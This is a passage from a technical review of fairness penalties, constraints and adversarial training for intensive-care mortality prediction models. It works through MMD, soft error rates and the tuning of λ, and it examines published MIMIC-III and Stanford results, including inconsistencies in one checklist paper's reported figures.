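If two women who died had scores of 0.2 and 0.8, and two men who died both had scores of 0.5, the means would be equal and the penalty above would be zero. But a threshold of 0.6 would flag one of the women and neither of the men.

A penalty on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) detects this. It starts from a kernel, a function that rates the similarity of two scores. Pfohl and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel,

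k(s, t) = exp(−(s − t)² / 2σ²)

which is 1 when two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ sets how quickly it falls.

Now pick pairs of patients at random, first two women, then two men, then one of each. If women and men have the same distribution of scores, the mixed pairs will be as similar on average as the others. If not, they will be less similar. As a formula, which Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022), in *Metrizing Fairness*, give in a more general form,

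MMD² = E[k(s, s′)] + E[k(t, t′)] − 2E[k(s, t)]

where s and s′ are the scores of two random women, t and t′ those of two random men, and E is the average. For the four patients above, with σ = 0.2, the average similarity is 0.51 between women, 1 between men and 0.32 in mixed pairs, counting each score's similarity to itself. MMD² is therefore about 0.86, even though the means are equal.

The first penalty is close to a special case of MMD², which becomes proportional to the squared difference in means when the kernel is very wide. The kernel width σ therefore controls how much of the distributions' shape the penalty captures. Computation grows with the square of the number of patients because MMD² compares them in pairs. As Rychener and colleagues note, this is prohibitive for a large training set, though it is manageable within a batch.

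There are many other distances between distributions, including the earth mover's distance. The common ones agree on when two distributions are equal but disagree on how far apart unequal ones are. Rychener and colleagues show that choosing a distance amounts to choosing a family of utility functions, which describe how much a person benefits from a given score. A small distance then means that neither group can expect to do much better than the other under any function in the family. This view is helpful, though in a hospital the benefit of a score depends on what the staff do with it.

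*A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (2017) proposes penalties that compare predictions for pairs of people from different groups who had similar outcomes. The group version lets differences in opposite directions cancel out across pairs, while the individual version penalises each pair's difference separately. In the four-patient example, the predictions in the mixed pairs differ by 0.3 in opposite directions, so the group penalty is zero but the individual penalty is not. The individual version seems too strict for mortality. Because both patients died, it would penalise a model for giving a man with failing organs a higher score than a woman whose death nobody could have foreseen.

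The penalty on average scores moves every score in a group by the same amount, whatever the patient's risk. Another method, Buyl and colleagues' "projection" penalty, can move different patients' scores by different amounts. It holds the model's scores fixed, finds the closest set of scores that meets the fairness criterion, and then penalises the distance between the two sets. On four non-medical datasets, about banking, credit, law school admissions and income, this gave a clearly better balance between fairness and AUROC than a penalty on the groups' averages when the target was demographic parity or equal opportunity.

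### Why counted errors need a substitute

A hospital that worries about missed deaths might prefer to penalise error rates directly. Makhija, De Brouwer and Krishnan (2024), in *Learning predictive checklists with probabilistic logic programming*, do this for a model that flags a patient when enough items on a learned checklist are true. Their penalty adds up the error-rate gaps over every pair of groups:

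R = Σ_(a,b) ( |FNR(a) − FNR(b)| + |FPR(a) − FPR(b)| )

Because it covers both patients who died and survivors, the target is equalised odds. Keeping only the FNR part would make it equal opportunity.

A penalty based on counted errors wouldn't change any parameter in step 6, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Suppose the threshold is 30% and a woman who died had a score of 25%. Raising her score to 26% leaves her unflagged, and the FNR stays the same until her score reaches the threshold, when it suddenly drops.

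The usual solution is to replace each yes-or-no flag with the risk score itself:

soft FNR(a) = average of (1 − score) over patients in group a who died

soft FPR(a) = average score over survivors in group a

These are the error rates to expect if staff flagged patients at random, with each patient's chance of being flagged equal to their score, so a patient with a score of 40% would have a 40% chance. Makhija and colleagues write their formula with yes-or-no predictions, but their model computes a probability during training, which presumably replaces the yes-or-no prediction in the formula.

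The soft FNR is one minus the group's mean score among patients who died, so the softened error-rate penalty compares the same averages as the equalised-odds penalty in the table above. It uses absolute values instead of squares, so its gradient with respect to the gap stays the same size until the gap is gone, while a squared penalty's gradient shrinks as the gap closes. With the example's means of 0.45 and 0.55, the soft FNR gap is 0.10, so at λ = 1 it would add about 19 times as much to the loss as the squared version.

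Soft and counted gaps can also differ widely. In the imaginary ward of 40 women and 60 men, the soft FNRs are 70.8% for women and 74.3% for men, a gap of 3.5 points, while the counted gap at a 30% threshold is 9.5 points. Buyl and colleagues warn about this mismatch because staff will probably still act on a fixed threshold.

One compromise is to pass the scores through an S-shaped curve centred on the threshold, such as 1/(1 + exp(−c(score − 0.3))). A larger c makes the curve steeper at the threshold and more like a real cut-off, but it also shrinks the gradient for scores far from the threshold. In the ward, the gap is 6.3 points with c = 10 and 9.5 points with c = 50. But with c = 50 the curve is almost flat for a patient with a score of 10%, so the penalty has almost no influence on that patient's score.

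Some criteria remain hard to penalise even with soft counts. For example, changing a score alters both the numerator and the denominator of precision. Buyl and colleagues had difficulty equalising precision with every method they tried, and some methods widened the gap.

### Pairs of groups, or each group against the whole

Pfohl and colleagues compare each group with all patients, and Makhija and colleagues compare groups in pairs. Buyl and colleagues prove that perfect equality is the same condition under both approaches, provided every patient belongs to exactly one group. The approaches differ when some inequality remains, as it always does in practice.

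A large group pulls the overall mean score close to its own. About 71% of the patients in the MIMIC-III cohort of Pfohl and colleagues are White and 29% are "Other". If the mean scores of the two groups differ by d, the White mean is 0.29d from the overall mean and the "Other" mean is 0.71d from it. The penalty squares these distances, so the "Other" term is about six times as large as the White term. With two groups this hardly matters, because both terms depend on the same d. With five groups, a small group with an unusual mean can account for most of the penalty, whether that mean reflects a real difference or chance.

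Comparing groups in pairs avoids measuring them against an average that consists mostly of one group. However, the number of pairs grows quickly, with one pair for two groups, three for three groups and ten for five. A sum over pairs can also fall while the term for one pair rises. Makhija and colleagues acknowledge this about their penalty and suggest weighting the pairs differently.

### Batches with few deaths

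The prediction loss is an average over patients, so a batch gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of it. But Rychener and colleagues observe that a single patient gives no meaningful estimate of the fairness penalty, and that the obvious estimate from a batch is biased.

For hospital mortality on MIMIC-III, Pfohl and colleagues used batches of 128 patients. At their cohort's death rates, a random batch contains about 12 patients who died, five or six of them women. It would contain only about two patients from the "Other" ethnicity group who died in intensive care, and nearly one batch in ten would have none. The code has to leave out the group's mean among those who died when there are no such patients to average.

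Chance differences between such small groups look like unfairness. If women and men who died have the same distribution of scores, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and a batch includes five of these women and seven of these men, R will average about 0.011 through chance alone. That is twice its value in the worked example, which had a real gap of ten points. Since a square cannot be negative, these errors don't cancel out over many batches.

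The excess grows with the spread of scores among patients who died, so a model can reduce it by giving those patients more similar scores, without becoming any fairer.

Larger batches make the penalty estimate more accurate. Buyl and colleagues computed a demographic-parity penalty for an unfair model of people's incomes, using batches of increasing size. Small batches overestimated the penalty, while batches of about 1,024 people came close to the value for the full test set of 39,133. They used 4,096 in their experiments to be safe. That penalty uses everyone in the batch, but an equal-opportunity penalty for mortality uses only the patients who died. A batch with 1,024 deaths would need about 10,800 MIMIC-III patients, roughly two fifths of the cohort.

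The other remedy is a better estimate. The squared MMD is convenient to correct because much of its bias comes from comparing patients with themselves, which always gives a similarity of 1. Rychener and colleagues combine a corrected estimate with specially constructed batches. They also correct the prediction loss, which those batches would otherwise distort. *Dr. FERMI* (2023) reports a similar problem with a more elaborate fairness method. Its algorithm does not converge when run directly on small batches, so the paper rewrites the objective as an average over individual training examples. Neither correction adds deaths to the data, and the estimates remain noisy.

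### Choosing λ

λ has no natural value, so Pfohl and colleagues tried ten, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 10, and reported accuracy and fairness at each. They left the other settings at the values that had worked best without a penalty. They used the penalised loss on patients held out from training to decide when to stop training and which version of a model to keep.

This leaves someone to decide how much accuracy a smaller gap is worth. Goswami, Chatterjee and Sekh (2026), in *FairMed-XGB*, hand the decision to an automatic search. Their penalty combines three measures of inequality between women and men, each with its own weight, and the search picks λ and the weights to maximise

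α × AUROC − (1 − α) × fairness loss

This doesn't remove the value judgement, since somebody must still set α. The fairness loss as written also includes the weights that the search is choosing, so the search can improve its result by setting them close to zero, without making the model fairer. A measure of fairness that doesn't depend on those weights would be safer.

*Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (2023) notes that penalties can perform very well when their strength, λ, is well tuned, but that they are sensitive to the type of model and the task because they use substitutes for the real fairness measures. λ therefore needs to be tuned again for each new mortality model, though a value that worked for an earlier one may be a useful starting point.

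### Constraints and adversaries

A hard constraint replaces λ with a limit. The team looks for the most accurate model in which, for example, no two groups differ by more than five percentage points in FNR or FPR. Makhija and colleagues include a model of this kind for comparison. It is a checklist fitted by integer programming, which searches over yes-or-no choices and so needs no gradients. Each pair of groups has its own limit of 0.05, so a small gap in one pair cannot offset a large gap in another.

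A five-point limit on the gap is also much easier to discuss with a clinician than a λ of 3.6. But the limit applies to patients in the training data, so the gap among new patients may still exceed it. For neural networks, hard constraints usually lead to optimisation problems that gradient methods handle badly, and Rychener and colleagues note that researchers typically relax the constraints in practice. A penalty is one such relaxation. In principle, it becomes a constraint of exact equality as λ approaches infinity, provided that R is zero only for models that meet the criterion.

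Lagrangian training lies between the two. It gives each constraint its own weight and adjusts the weights during training:

new weight = old weight + step size × (gap − limit), but never below zero

With a limit of 0.05, a step size of 2 and a weight of 1, a gap of 0.10 raises the weight to 1.1. If the gap then falls to 0.03, the weight drops to 1.06. The penalty grows only while the gap is above the limit, and shrinks when the gap is below it. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed penalties could overstate how much performance is lost to fairness, compared with this approach. The approach's guarantees typically hold only for convex problems, which are bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and neural networks are not convex. They mention a modified version that has worked in practice on non-convex problems, but leave open whether it would give better trade-offs for clinical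 models.

*Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) builds the constraint into the network as a layer that guarantees the chosen fairness criterion and lets gradients pass through. The paper reports consistent improvements over common methods that act during or after training. Extending such layers to non-convex constraints remains future work.

Adversarial training needs no formula for the gap. A second network, the adversary, tries to guess a patient's group from the mortality model's scores or internal calculations. The mortality model then trains on

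prediction loss − λ × adversary's loss

so it gains when the adversary guesses badly. If even a good adversary can do no better than chance, the scores carry no information about group, which is demographic parity. Telling the adversary whether the patient died changes the target to equalised odds. The method can detect differences that a comparison of averages would miss, but the two networks have to learn in step. Buyl and colleagues tried several adversaries before settling on a small one, with 32 units in a single hidden layer, because it gave the most stable results.

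### Who needs to know the patient's group

All these methods need each patient's group during training to compute the gap. The finished model doesn't have to use the group, because the group enters through R, while the risk score depends on x, and the team can leave gender and ethnicity out of x. Buyl and colleagues left both out, whereas Pfohl and colleagues included them as inputs.

Leaving the group out of the inputs does not by itself make a model fair. Rychener and colleagues point out that the rest of a person's data usually reveals the group very reliably. In intensive care, creatinine or haemoglobin would give a model some indication of a patient's gender.

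Missing labels are a harder problem. A patient with no recorded ethnicity can still receive a risk score, but the team must decide whether to omit that patient from R or treat "unknown" as a group. Ellen and colleagues found that SOFA-2 seriously underestimated the risk of such patients. If the team omits them, the penalty does not account for them. If it treats them as a group, the penalty is used to equalise predictions for people who may have little in common except that their ethnicity was not recorded.

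## What did a gender and ethnicity penalty do to a checklist model on MIMIC-III?

Makhija and colleagues report that their penalty shrank most of the error-rate gaps between groups in a mortality checklist, two of them by more than 90%, and lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. However, their accuracy figures and their error rates for each group cannot describe the same model. It is therefore unclear how much the penalty reduced accuracy, or even whether the penalised checklist correctly predicted more deaths or fewer.

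### Checklists learned from data

A predictive checklist is a short list of yes-or-no items that predicts an outcome when enough of them are true. Every item counts equally, so staff can use the list on paper. Zhang, Morris and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Optimal Predictive Checklists*, fitted one for intensive-care patients on continuous dialysis. It predicts death if at least two of these six items are true:

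- ALT, a liver enzyme, is 16 IU/L or more.
- Bicarbonate is 17 mmol/L or less.
- Blood pH is 7.22 or less.
- The dose of norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, is at least 0.1 mcg/kg/min.
- Red cell distribution width, which measures how much red blood cells vary in size, is 19.2% or more.
- The patient has been in intensive care for at least 117.3 hours.

Zhang and colleagues find such lists by integer programming. The search counts errors exactly, but it can only choose among candidate items that already exist, such as a blood test cut at a few fixed values. That works for a single result but not so well for 24 hourly heart rates. ProbChecklist, the model of Makhija and colleagues, learns its items from the hourly series:

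1. A small neural network reads each series and estimates the probability that each of two items is true.
2. The model combines all the item probabilities into the probability that at least T items are true. This is its risk score during training.
3. After training, an item counts as true if its probability is above a cut-off τ, and the checklist flags the patient if at least T items are true.

Suppose three items have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and T is 2. The chance that at least two are true is 0.62. With τ at 0.5, the first two items count as true and the checklist flags the patient, but with τ at 0.7, only the first counts and the checklist does not flag the patient. The team sets τ after training, and the choice has a large effect on both error rates.

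The mortality model has ten series and 20 items, so step 2 has to cover about a million combinations of true and false. The team kept only ten series mainly because of the memory this requires. The learned items are also harder to understand than a cut-off for blood pH. The team inspected plots to work out that one heart-rate item was true when the rate was fairly steady between roughly the 11th and 16th hours, and false when it suddenly peaked.

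### The mortality experiment

The data came from the MIMIC-Extract pipeline and covered the first 24 hours. The ten series were heart rate, mean and diastolic blood pressure, oxygen saturation, respiratory rate, temperature, glucose, blood urea nitrogen, white blood cell count and creatinine. For the fairness experiment, the team added gender and ethnicity to the inputs and merged ethnicity into Black, White and Others. The checklist could therefore use a patient's group directly, which may have widened the gaps that the penalty was meant to close.

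Deaths were rare in the extracted data, so Makhija and colleagues randomly dropped survivors to raise the share of patients who died to 25%. Doing the same in the 24-hour cohort that Pfohl and colleagues rebuilt would mean discarding about seven in ten survivors. Makhija's team trained on 6,912 patients, tuned on 768 and tested on 2,048.

Dropping survivors at random should not change a model's FNR or FPR on average, because FNR depends only on patients who died and FPR only on survivors. It does change accuracy and precision. On a real ward, where there are many more survivors for each death, a larger share of the model's alarms will be false than in the test.

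The penalty is the sum of FNR and FPR gaps over pairs of groups. The paper does not give the value of λ or show how the gaps change with it, so the results cover only one value of λ when they should cover a range.

### Gaps before and after

The comparison model is a checklist built by integer programming that splits each input at its mean. Its fairness version limits every gap to five percentage points. The figures below are gaps in percentage points.

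| Groups | Error rate | ProbChecklist, no penalty | ProbChecklist, penalty | Integer programme, no limit | Integer programme, limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | FPR | 31.1 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Women and men | FNR | 12.7 | 10.3 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| White and Black | FPR | 22.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| White and Black | FNR | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Black and Others | FPR | 27.3 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
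| Black and Others | FNR | 2.0 | 2.1 | 15.2 | 4.9 |
| White and Others | FPR | 5.3 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 0.07 |
| White and Others | FNR | 2.0 | 0.6 | 18.2 | 1.7 |

Nearly all of ProbChecklist's improvement is in the false positive rate (FPR) gaps. The penalty reduces the sum of the four FPR gaps from 85.7 points to 12.1, but the sum of the four false negative rate (FNR) gaps only from 20.7 to 15.8. We would expect this from a penalty on the sum of FPR and FNR gaps, since the FPR gaps made up most of it. A hospital that mainly worries about missed deaths would gain little, since the FNR gap between women and men is still more than ten points.

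The FNR gap between Black patients and Others grew by 0.1 points. A penalty on the sum allows this, but chance alone could easily produce such a small change.

The integer-programme checklist had smaller gender gaps without any fairness limit than ProbChecklist had with its penalty. This result is less impressive because the unconstrained integer-programme checklist flagged only about 14% of the patients who died and 4% of the survivors in the paper's main performance comparison. A model that flags so few survivors has little room for a large FPR gap between women and men. The unconstrained checklist had large FNR gaps between Others and both White and Black patients, and the limit brought both gaps below five points. The White–Black FNR gap rose a little, which the limit allows. The paper gives no accuracy for the constrained version, so the limit's effect on accuracy is unknown.

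With three groups, the largest pairwise gap must equal the sum of the other two, apart from rounding. ProbChecklist's ethnicity gaps pass this check (22.0 + 5.3 = 27.3, for example). The constrained integer programme's FPR gaps do not, because 0.8 and 0.07 don't add up to 1.6. The 0.07 is probably a minor typo for 0.7.

### Accuracy, and predicting survival for everyone

Makhija and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 75.99% to 72.41% after they added the penalty. Precision fell from 0.648 to 0.553, and recall rose from 0.117 to 0.256. They consider the higher recall a positive development.

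A rule that predicts survival for everyone would be right for about 75% of these patients. The unpenalised checklist, with 76% accuracy, beats that rule by one point, and the penalised one falls short of it by more than two. The rule misses every death, so accuracy is a bad measure of how much the penalty worsened the predictions. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by repeating patients from the rarer class until half of each dataset has the outcome. Predicting survival for everyone is then right 50% of the time. On the 48-hour benchmark cohort, their best checklist was wrong for about 29% of test patients and logistic regression for 25%.

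Turning the rates into patients reveals a second problem. If exactly a quarter of the 2,048 test patients died, there were 512 deaths and 1,536 survivors:

| | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths flagged (from recall) | 60 | 131 |
| Survivors flagged (from precision) | 33 | 106 |
| Accuracy implied by these counts | 76.3% | 76.2% |
| Accuracy reported | 76.0% | 72.4% |

The figures in the first column fit the reported accuracy well, but those in the second do not. A model whose flags are correct more than half the time is more accurate than a rule that flags nobody, so the penalised checklist, with a precision of 55%, must be more accurate than that rule on the same patients. Its accuracy, recall and precision would be consistent if 29% of the patients had died. The two columns may therefore come from different test sets, or the figures may be averages over several training runs,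 which need not fit exactly. If the recall and precision are right, the penalty reduced accuracy very little.

On a ward where 9.4% of patients die, as in the cohort of Pfohl and colleagues, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 36% without the penalty and 28% with it.

The higher recall isn't good evidence for the penalty either, because tuning the checklist differently could also raise recall. In a separate test without the penalty, choosing the cut-off τ to maximise F1 instead of accuracy raised recall from 0.24 to 0.58, while accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.5%. In the main performance comparison, an unpenalised ProbChecklist had an accuracy of 77.6%, a precision of 0.642 and a recall of 0.247. It caught nearly as many deaths as the penalised checklist, with fewer false alarms. The unpenalised model in the fairness experiment therefore seems to have been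 an unusually weak baseline.

### Error rates that cannot belong to one model

In an appendix, Makhija and colleagues list the error rates behind the gaps, to check that the penalty did not harm the groups the checklist had worked well for.

| Group | FPR, no penalty | FPR, penalty | FNR, no penalty | FNR, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 71.9% | 19.0% | 9.9% | 69.8% |
| Men | 49.7% | 12.7% | 29.3% | 85.1% |
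| White | 78.2% | 7.2% | 93.7% | 8.7% |
| Black | 66.1% | 5.6% | 82.4% | 6.0% |
| Others | 72.4% | 6.4% | 91.3% | 8.1% |

Alarmingly, the checklist missed most of the women and men who died once the penalty was added. Of every 100 women who died, it flagged 90 before the penalty and 30 after. For men, the number fell from 71 to 15. Makhija and colleagues mention that the false negative rate rose for both groups, but they don't discuss how large the rise is or how it fits with the rest of the results.

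The recall figures are inconsistent with the FNRs in these rows. Every patient who died is recorded as female or male, so the overall FNR is a weighted average of the two groups' rates. Whatever the mix of women and men, it must lie between 9.9% and 29.3% without the penalty, and between 69.8% and 85.1% with it. The recall figures imply an overall FNR of 88.3% without the penalty and 74.4% with it. So missed deaths became much more common with the penalty according to the rates by gender, but less common according to recall.

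The ethnicity rows conflict with the gender rows. White, Black and Others also cover everyone, so the ethnicity rows imply an overall FNR between 82.4% and 93.7% without the penalty, but the gender rows imply one below 30%. With the penalty, the ethnicity rows imply an overall FNR below 9%, and the gender rows imply one near 70% or above.

The ethnicity rows are also implausible if taken at face value. Without the penalty, the checklist would flag 78% of White survivors but 6% of the White patients who died. If a quarter of each group died, its accuracy would be between 18% and 30%, far worse than guessing. With the penalty, accuracy would rise to between 92% and 94%, but the reported figure is 72.4%. A penalty that pulls a model away from its ordinary prediction loss could hardly cause such an improvement.

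The conflict also affects the main gap results. The recall and precision figures imply that the unpenalised checklist flagged about 2% of survivors, or 33 of 1,536. For the FPRs of women and men to differ by 31.1 points, one of them must be at least 31.1%. Women made up about 42% of the survivors in the cohort of Pfohl and colleagues. At that share, the checklist would have flagged at least 13% of all survivors, or about 200. The paper's largest reported reduction for gender therefore starts from a gap that the model in the accuracy comparison could not have had.

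Most of the published gaps do not match the group rates. The FPRs for women and men differ by 22.2 points without the penalty and 6.3 points with it, but the published gaps are 31.1 and 8.9 points. Only the rows for the three ethnicity groups with the penalty match.

A mislabelled column could explain some of this. If the "FNR" figures for ethnicity are really true positive rates, the unpenalised checklist flagged most patients in every group, which is similar to the gender rows. The gaps would be unaffected, because two groups' true positive rates differ by as much as their FNRs. But the penalised checklist would then flag only 8.7% of White patients who died and 7.2% of those who survived, so it would hardly distinguish deaths from survivals, a severe case of levelling down. This explanation is only a guess, and it would still conflict with the accuracy figures.

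The team may also have trained separate models for gender and ethnicity, or used different values of the threshold τ before and after the penalty. Different thresholds would seriously weaken the comparison, because changing τ can shrink a gap without any penalty. In the imaginary ward of 40 women and 60 men, raising τ from 10% to 30% cuts the FPR gap from 15.8 to 6.3 points. The gender rows look rather like this, because after the penalty the model flags far fewer patients of both genders and misses many more deaths.

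Makhija and colleagues posted the preprint on 25 November 2024 and had not revised it by March 2025. There seems to be no later version that resolves the conflict. The paper links to an anonymous code repository, and rerunning the experiment with τ and the test patients held fixed would be the best way to settle the matter.

The experiment supports only a narrow conclusion so far. Makhija and colleagues added an error-rate penalty to a checklist and then measured much smaller FPR gaps and modest changes in FNR gaps. The results do not establish how much of the change came from the penalty. They also don't show how much accuracy was lost in exchange for fairness, because the reported 3.6-point fall in accuracy conflicts with the precision and recall reported beside it. It is also unknown whether women, men or any ethnicity group received better predictions.

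### Checklists with hard limits

Zhang and colleagues provide clearer evidence on a related task, predicting hospital death for 1,722 intensive-care patients on continuous dialysis, about half of whom died. To limit missed deaths, the team looked for the checklist with the lowest FPR among those that missed at most 20% of deaths in the training data. It then added limits for six groups defined by sex and ethnicity (White, Black or Other). No two groups' FPRs could differ by more than 15 percentage points, and no group's FNR could exceed 20%.

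| | Training, no group limits | Training, group limits | Test, no group limits | Test, group limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall FPR | 43.9% | 52.2% | 52.6% | 55.1% |
| Overall FNR | 20.0% | 17.5% | 22.2% | 19.6% |
| Largest FPR gap (points) | 24.3 | 13.9 | 54.5 | 38.3 |
| Highest FNR in any group | 33.3% | 18.1% | 62.5% | 50.0% |

The checklist with group limits is the six-item list above. It met both limits in the training data, but its FPR was 8.3 points higher than without them. On new patients it exceeded both limits by a wide margin, though the gaps between groups were smaller than without the limits. The groups were small, which probably explains much of the difference between training and test results.

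Without group limits, the largest test gap was between Black women and White men. The checklist wrongly predicted death for every Black woman in the test set who survived, and for 45.5% of the surviving White men. With the limits, the rate fell to 83.3% for Black women and rose to 52.7% for White men. The gap shrank by 23.9 percentage points, 16.7 from fewer false alarms for Black women and 7.2 from more false alarms for White men. But the share of deaths the checklist missed among Black women rose from 25% to 50%. Even the fairer checklist wrongly predicted death for more than half of all survivors, so a hospital seems unlikely to use either version.

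Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Multimodal Checklists for Interpretable Clinical Time Series Prediction*, applied fairness constraints to checklists for 13 clinical conditions in MIMIC-IV. The constrained checklists reached their fairness targets but predicted less well. They identified conditions rather than predicting death, so the size of the loss may differ for mortality models.

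## What do penalties cost across many models, outcomes and groups?

Penalties for equal opportunity and equalised odds usually make a model's predictions worse for every group, and increasingly so as the penalty weight λ grows. Penalties for demographic parity have less predictable effects and sometimes worsen predictions very little. Both findings come from the largest experiment on the question, in which Pfohl and colleagues trained thousands of neural networks on three databases, including MIMIC-III. Two papers from 2026 report only tiny drops in performance. Both use demographic parity penalties, so they conflict with the larger experiment less than they seem to, and each has problems that make its small drop hard to interpret.

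### The experiment

A single model on a single dataset, such as the mortality checklist of Makhija and colleagues, can't show whether a loss is typical. Pfohl and colleagues repeated one procedure for 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient attribute:

| Database | Patients | Outcomes | Attributes | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford hospital records | 198,644 | Death in hospital; stay of a week or more; readmission within 30 days | Gender, ethnicity, age | 9 |
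| Optum insurance claims | 8,074,571 | Stay of a week or more; readmission within 30 days | Gender, age | 4 |
| MIMIC-III | 26,170 | Death in intensive care; death in hospital; intensive-care stay over three days; intensive-care stay over seven days | Gender, ethnicity, age | 12 |

For each combination they tried six penalties, each at ten values of λ from 0.001 to 10. The penalties targeted demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalised odds, and compared either the groups' average scores or, using the maximum mean discrepancy, their whole score distributions.

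On the Stanford and MIMIC-III data, the team trained every version ten times, each time holding back a different tenth of the training patients to decide when to stop training. It then tested all ten models on the same separate tenth of the cohort. The Optum data were so large that one training run per version was enough. In total, the team trained 12,840 penalised networks.

The MIMIC-III models used 21,026 yes-or-no inputs, such as whether a laboratory result was above its normal range in the last four hours.

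Without a penalty, the models' ranking performance and average scores differed substantially between groups. The gaps between women and men tended to be smaller than the gaps between ethnic or age groups. Calibration, however, was good in every group and differed only slightly between groups, so there was little miscalibration that a penalty could incidentally correct.

### Ranking performance as λ rises

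For equal opportunity and equalised odds, a larger λ almost always meant worse performance in every group, including those with the worst predictions to begin with. Pfohl and colleagues measured performance with AUROC, average precision (a summary of precision at every level of recall) and the ordinary prediction loss. This goes further than levelling down, because the penalty harms the worse-off groups as well as the better-off ones.

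Some demographic parity penalties lowered performance about as much as the other penalties did, while others changed it very little, as in the Stanford readmission models for gender and age. In a few cases, performance improved for at least one group, including in some Stanford models of hospital death.

The clearest improvement was for Black patients in the Stanford readmission model. With a demographic parity penalty at λ = 3.6, the model's AUROC for these patients rose from 0.66 to 0.69 and its average precision from 0.15 to 0.17. Chance could explain much of this improvement, because a tenth of the Stanford cohort would include only about 780 Black patients, of whom about 45 were readmitted, and the example comes from a very large number of comparisons.

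The penalties usually reduced the gap they targeted. Penalising differences in equal opportunity between women and men was less successful for readmission at Stanford, and one equal opportunity penalty widened its target gap from 0.0056 to 0.0069. The increase is small, but a hospital that accepted worse predictions to narrow the gap would have ended up with a wider one.

Reducing one gap could also widen another. In the Stanford models of hospital death, equal opportunity penalties moved the scores further from demographic parity for gender, ethnicity and age. For readmission, the same kind of penalty moved the scores closer to demographic parity for age. Because a penalty for one criterion can help or harm another, a team has to measure both.

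Pfohl and colleagues also checked how well the models ranked patients from one group against patients from the others. This ranking mostly got worse as λ rose. In some models, the groups' results moved closer together, with at least one group's results improving while others' got worse. For hospital deaths at Stanford, only the demographic parity penalties had this effect.

### Calibration as λ rises

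Penalties for equal opportunity and equalised odds generally worsened calibration within groups, especially at larger λ. Demographic parity penalties often had much less effect, though in some models they worsened calibration by a similar amount.

All three kinds of penalty could also make the same score correspond to different risks in different groups, and the harm was sometimes concentrated in a few groups. As Pfohl and colleagues emphasised in a conference poster, this happened independently of changes in overall calibration. A penalised model's predicted death rate could therefore match the actual rate across a whole unit, while a score of 30% corresponded to a true risk of 25% in one group and 40% in another. Among the Stanford models of hospital death with an age penalty, overall calibration depended heavily on the kind of penalty, but the differences between age groups were similar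 under all of them.

The experiment shows that the unavoidable conflict between calibration and the other criteria is noticeable in ordinary hospital data, and that its size varies greatly with the outcome, the attribute and the penalty.

### Deaths on MIMIC-III

Four of the 25 combinations concern death in intensive care or in hospital on MIMIC-III, with gender or ethnicity as the attribute. Their results appear only as plots in the supplement, and all the numbers quoted above are from Stanford.

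Pfohl and colleagues describe their main findings as general trends across the databases. On MIMIC-III, increasing λ for equal opportunity and equalised odds penalties is therefore expected to lower ranking performance and worsen calibration for women and men, and for White and "Other" patients. It is unclear what to expect from demographic parity penalties.

The size of the loss may be quite different from Stanford's, because the groups differ in other ways:

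| | Stanford | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths, women | 1.61% | 10.2% |
| Hospital deaths, men | 2.71% | 8.89% |
| Hospital deaths, ethnicity groups | 1.80% to 3.27% | 8.95% and 10.6% |

At Stanford, the death rate for men was about 1.7 times that for women, while on MIMIC-III the rate for women was about 1.15 times that for men. The two ethnicity groups on MIMIC-III also have fairly similar death rates. When death rates are similar, a demographic parity penalty has less real difference in risk to suppress, so it could well reduce model performance less on MIMIC-III.

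The penalties' effect on performance is hard to measure precisely. A tenth of the MIMIC-III cohort has about 250 hospital deaths, roughly 80 of them in the "Other" group, and about 140 deaths in intensive care, roughly 50 of them in that group. The error bars in the plots show how much ten models differed when tested on the same patients. They don't show how much the results might change with different test patients, so they make small effects look more certain than they are.

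### How much of the loss comes from the method

Pfohl and colleagues caution that penalties may exaggerate the trade-off compared with training under explicit constraints. Excessive weights alone should not matter much here, because the experiment covers ten values of λ and someone who wants a gap below a certain size can choose the smallest λ that achieves it. For neural networks, however, constrained training might find a better model that no fixed λ would reach.

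Three other features of the experiment may have increased the measured loss. The most obvious is that the penalised models used settings chosen for unpenalised training, and might have done better with settings tuned for them.

Small batches are probably a more serious problem. The Stanford models of hospital death were trained in batches of 512 patients. At that database's death rates, a batch would have an average of about 11 deaths, including about 0.4 among Black patients. An equal opportunity penalty by ethnicity would therefore have compared averages based on one or two people, and many batches would have had no Black patients who died. Penalizing the resulting chance differences pushes a model to give all the patients who died more similar scores, which makes the sickest patients harder to rank in every group.

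A demographic parity penalty uses the whole batch, which would include about 20 Black patients, so its estimates are much less noisy than those of an equal opportunity penalty. Small batches could explain part of the difference between the penalties, though nobody seems to have tested this. If so, larger batches would reduce the performance lost to the equal opportunity penalty without changing the criterion.

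The penalty's logarithmic scale may also have damaged calibration, because differences between logarithms shrink as scores approach 100%. Suppose two groups have typical scores of 2% and 4%. Raising every patient's score by the same amount on the log-odds scale, so that the typical scores become about 50% and 67%, keeps patients in the same order but reduces the squared difference between the logarithms by about 82%. A heavily penalised model can therefore appear fairer by overstating everyone's risk.

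The Stanford plots are consistent with this. About 2% of patients died in hospital, and the axis for signed calibration error on this outcome runs from zero to about −0.5, with negative values meaning the model overestimated risk. Some penalised models apparently overestimated it by tens of percentage points. No fairness criterion requires an error like that. A team could try to remove it with a different scale or by correcting the scores after training. However, *Recommendations for algorithmic fairness assessments of predictive models in healthcare* (Pfohl, 2021) found that recalibrating a model does not preserve equalised odds.

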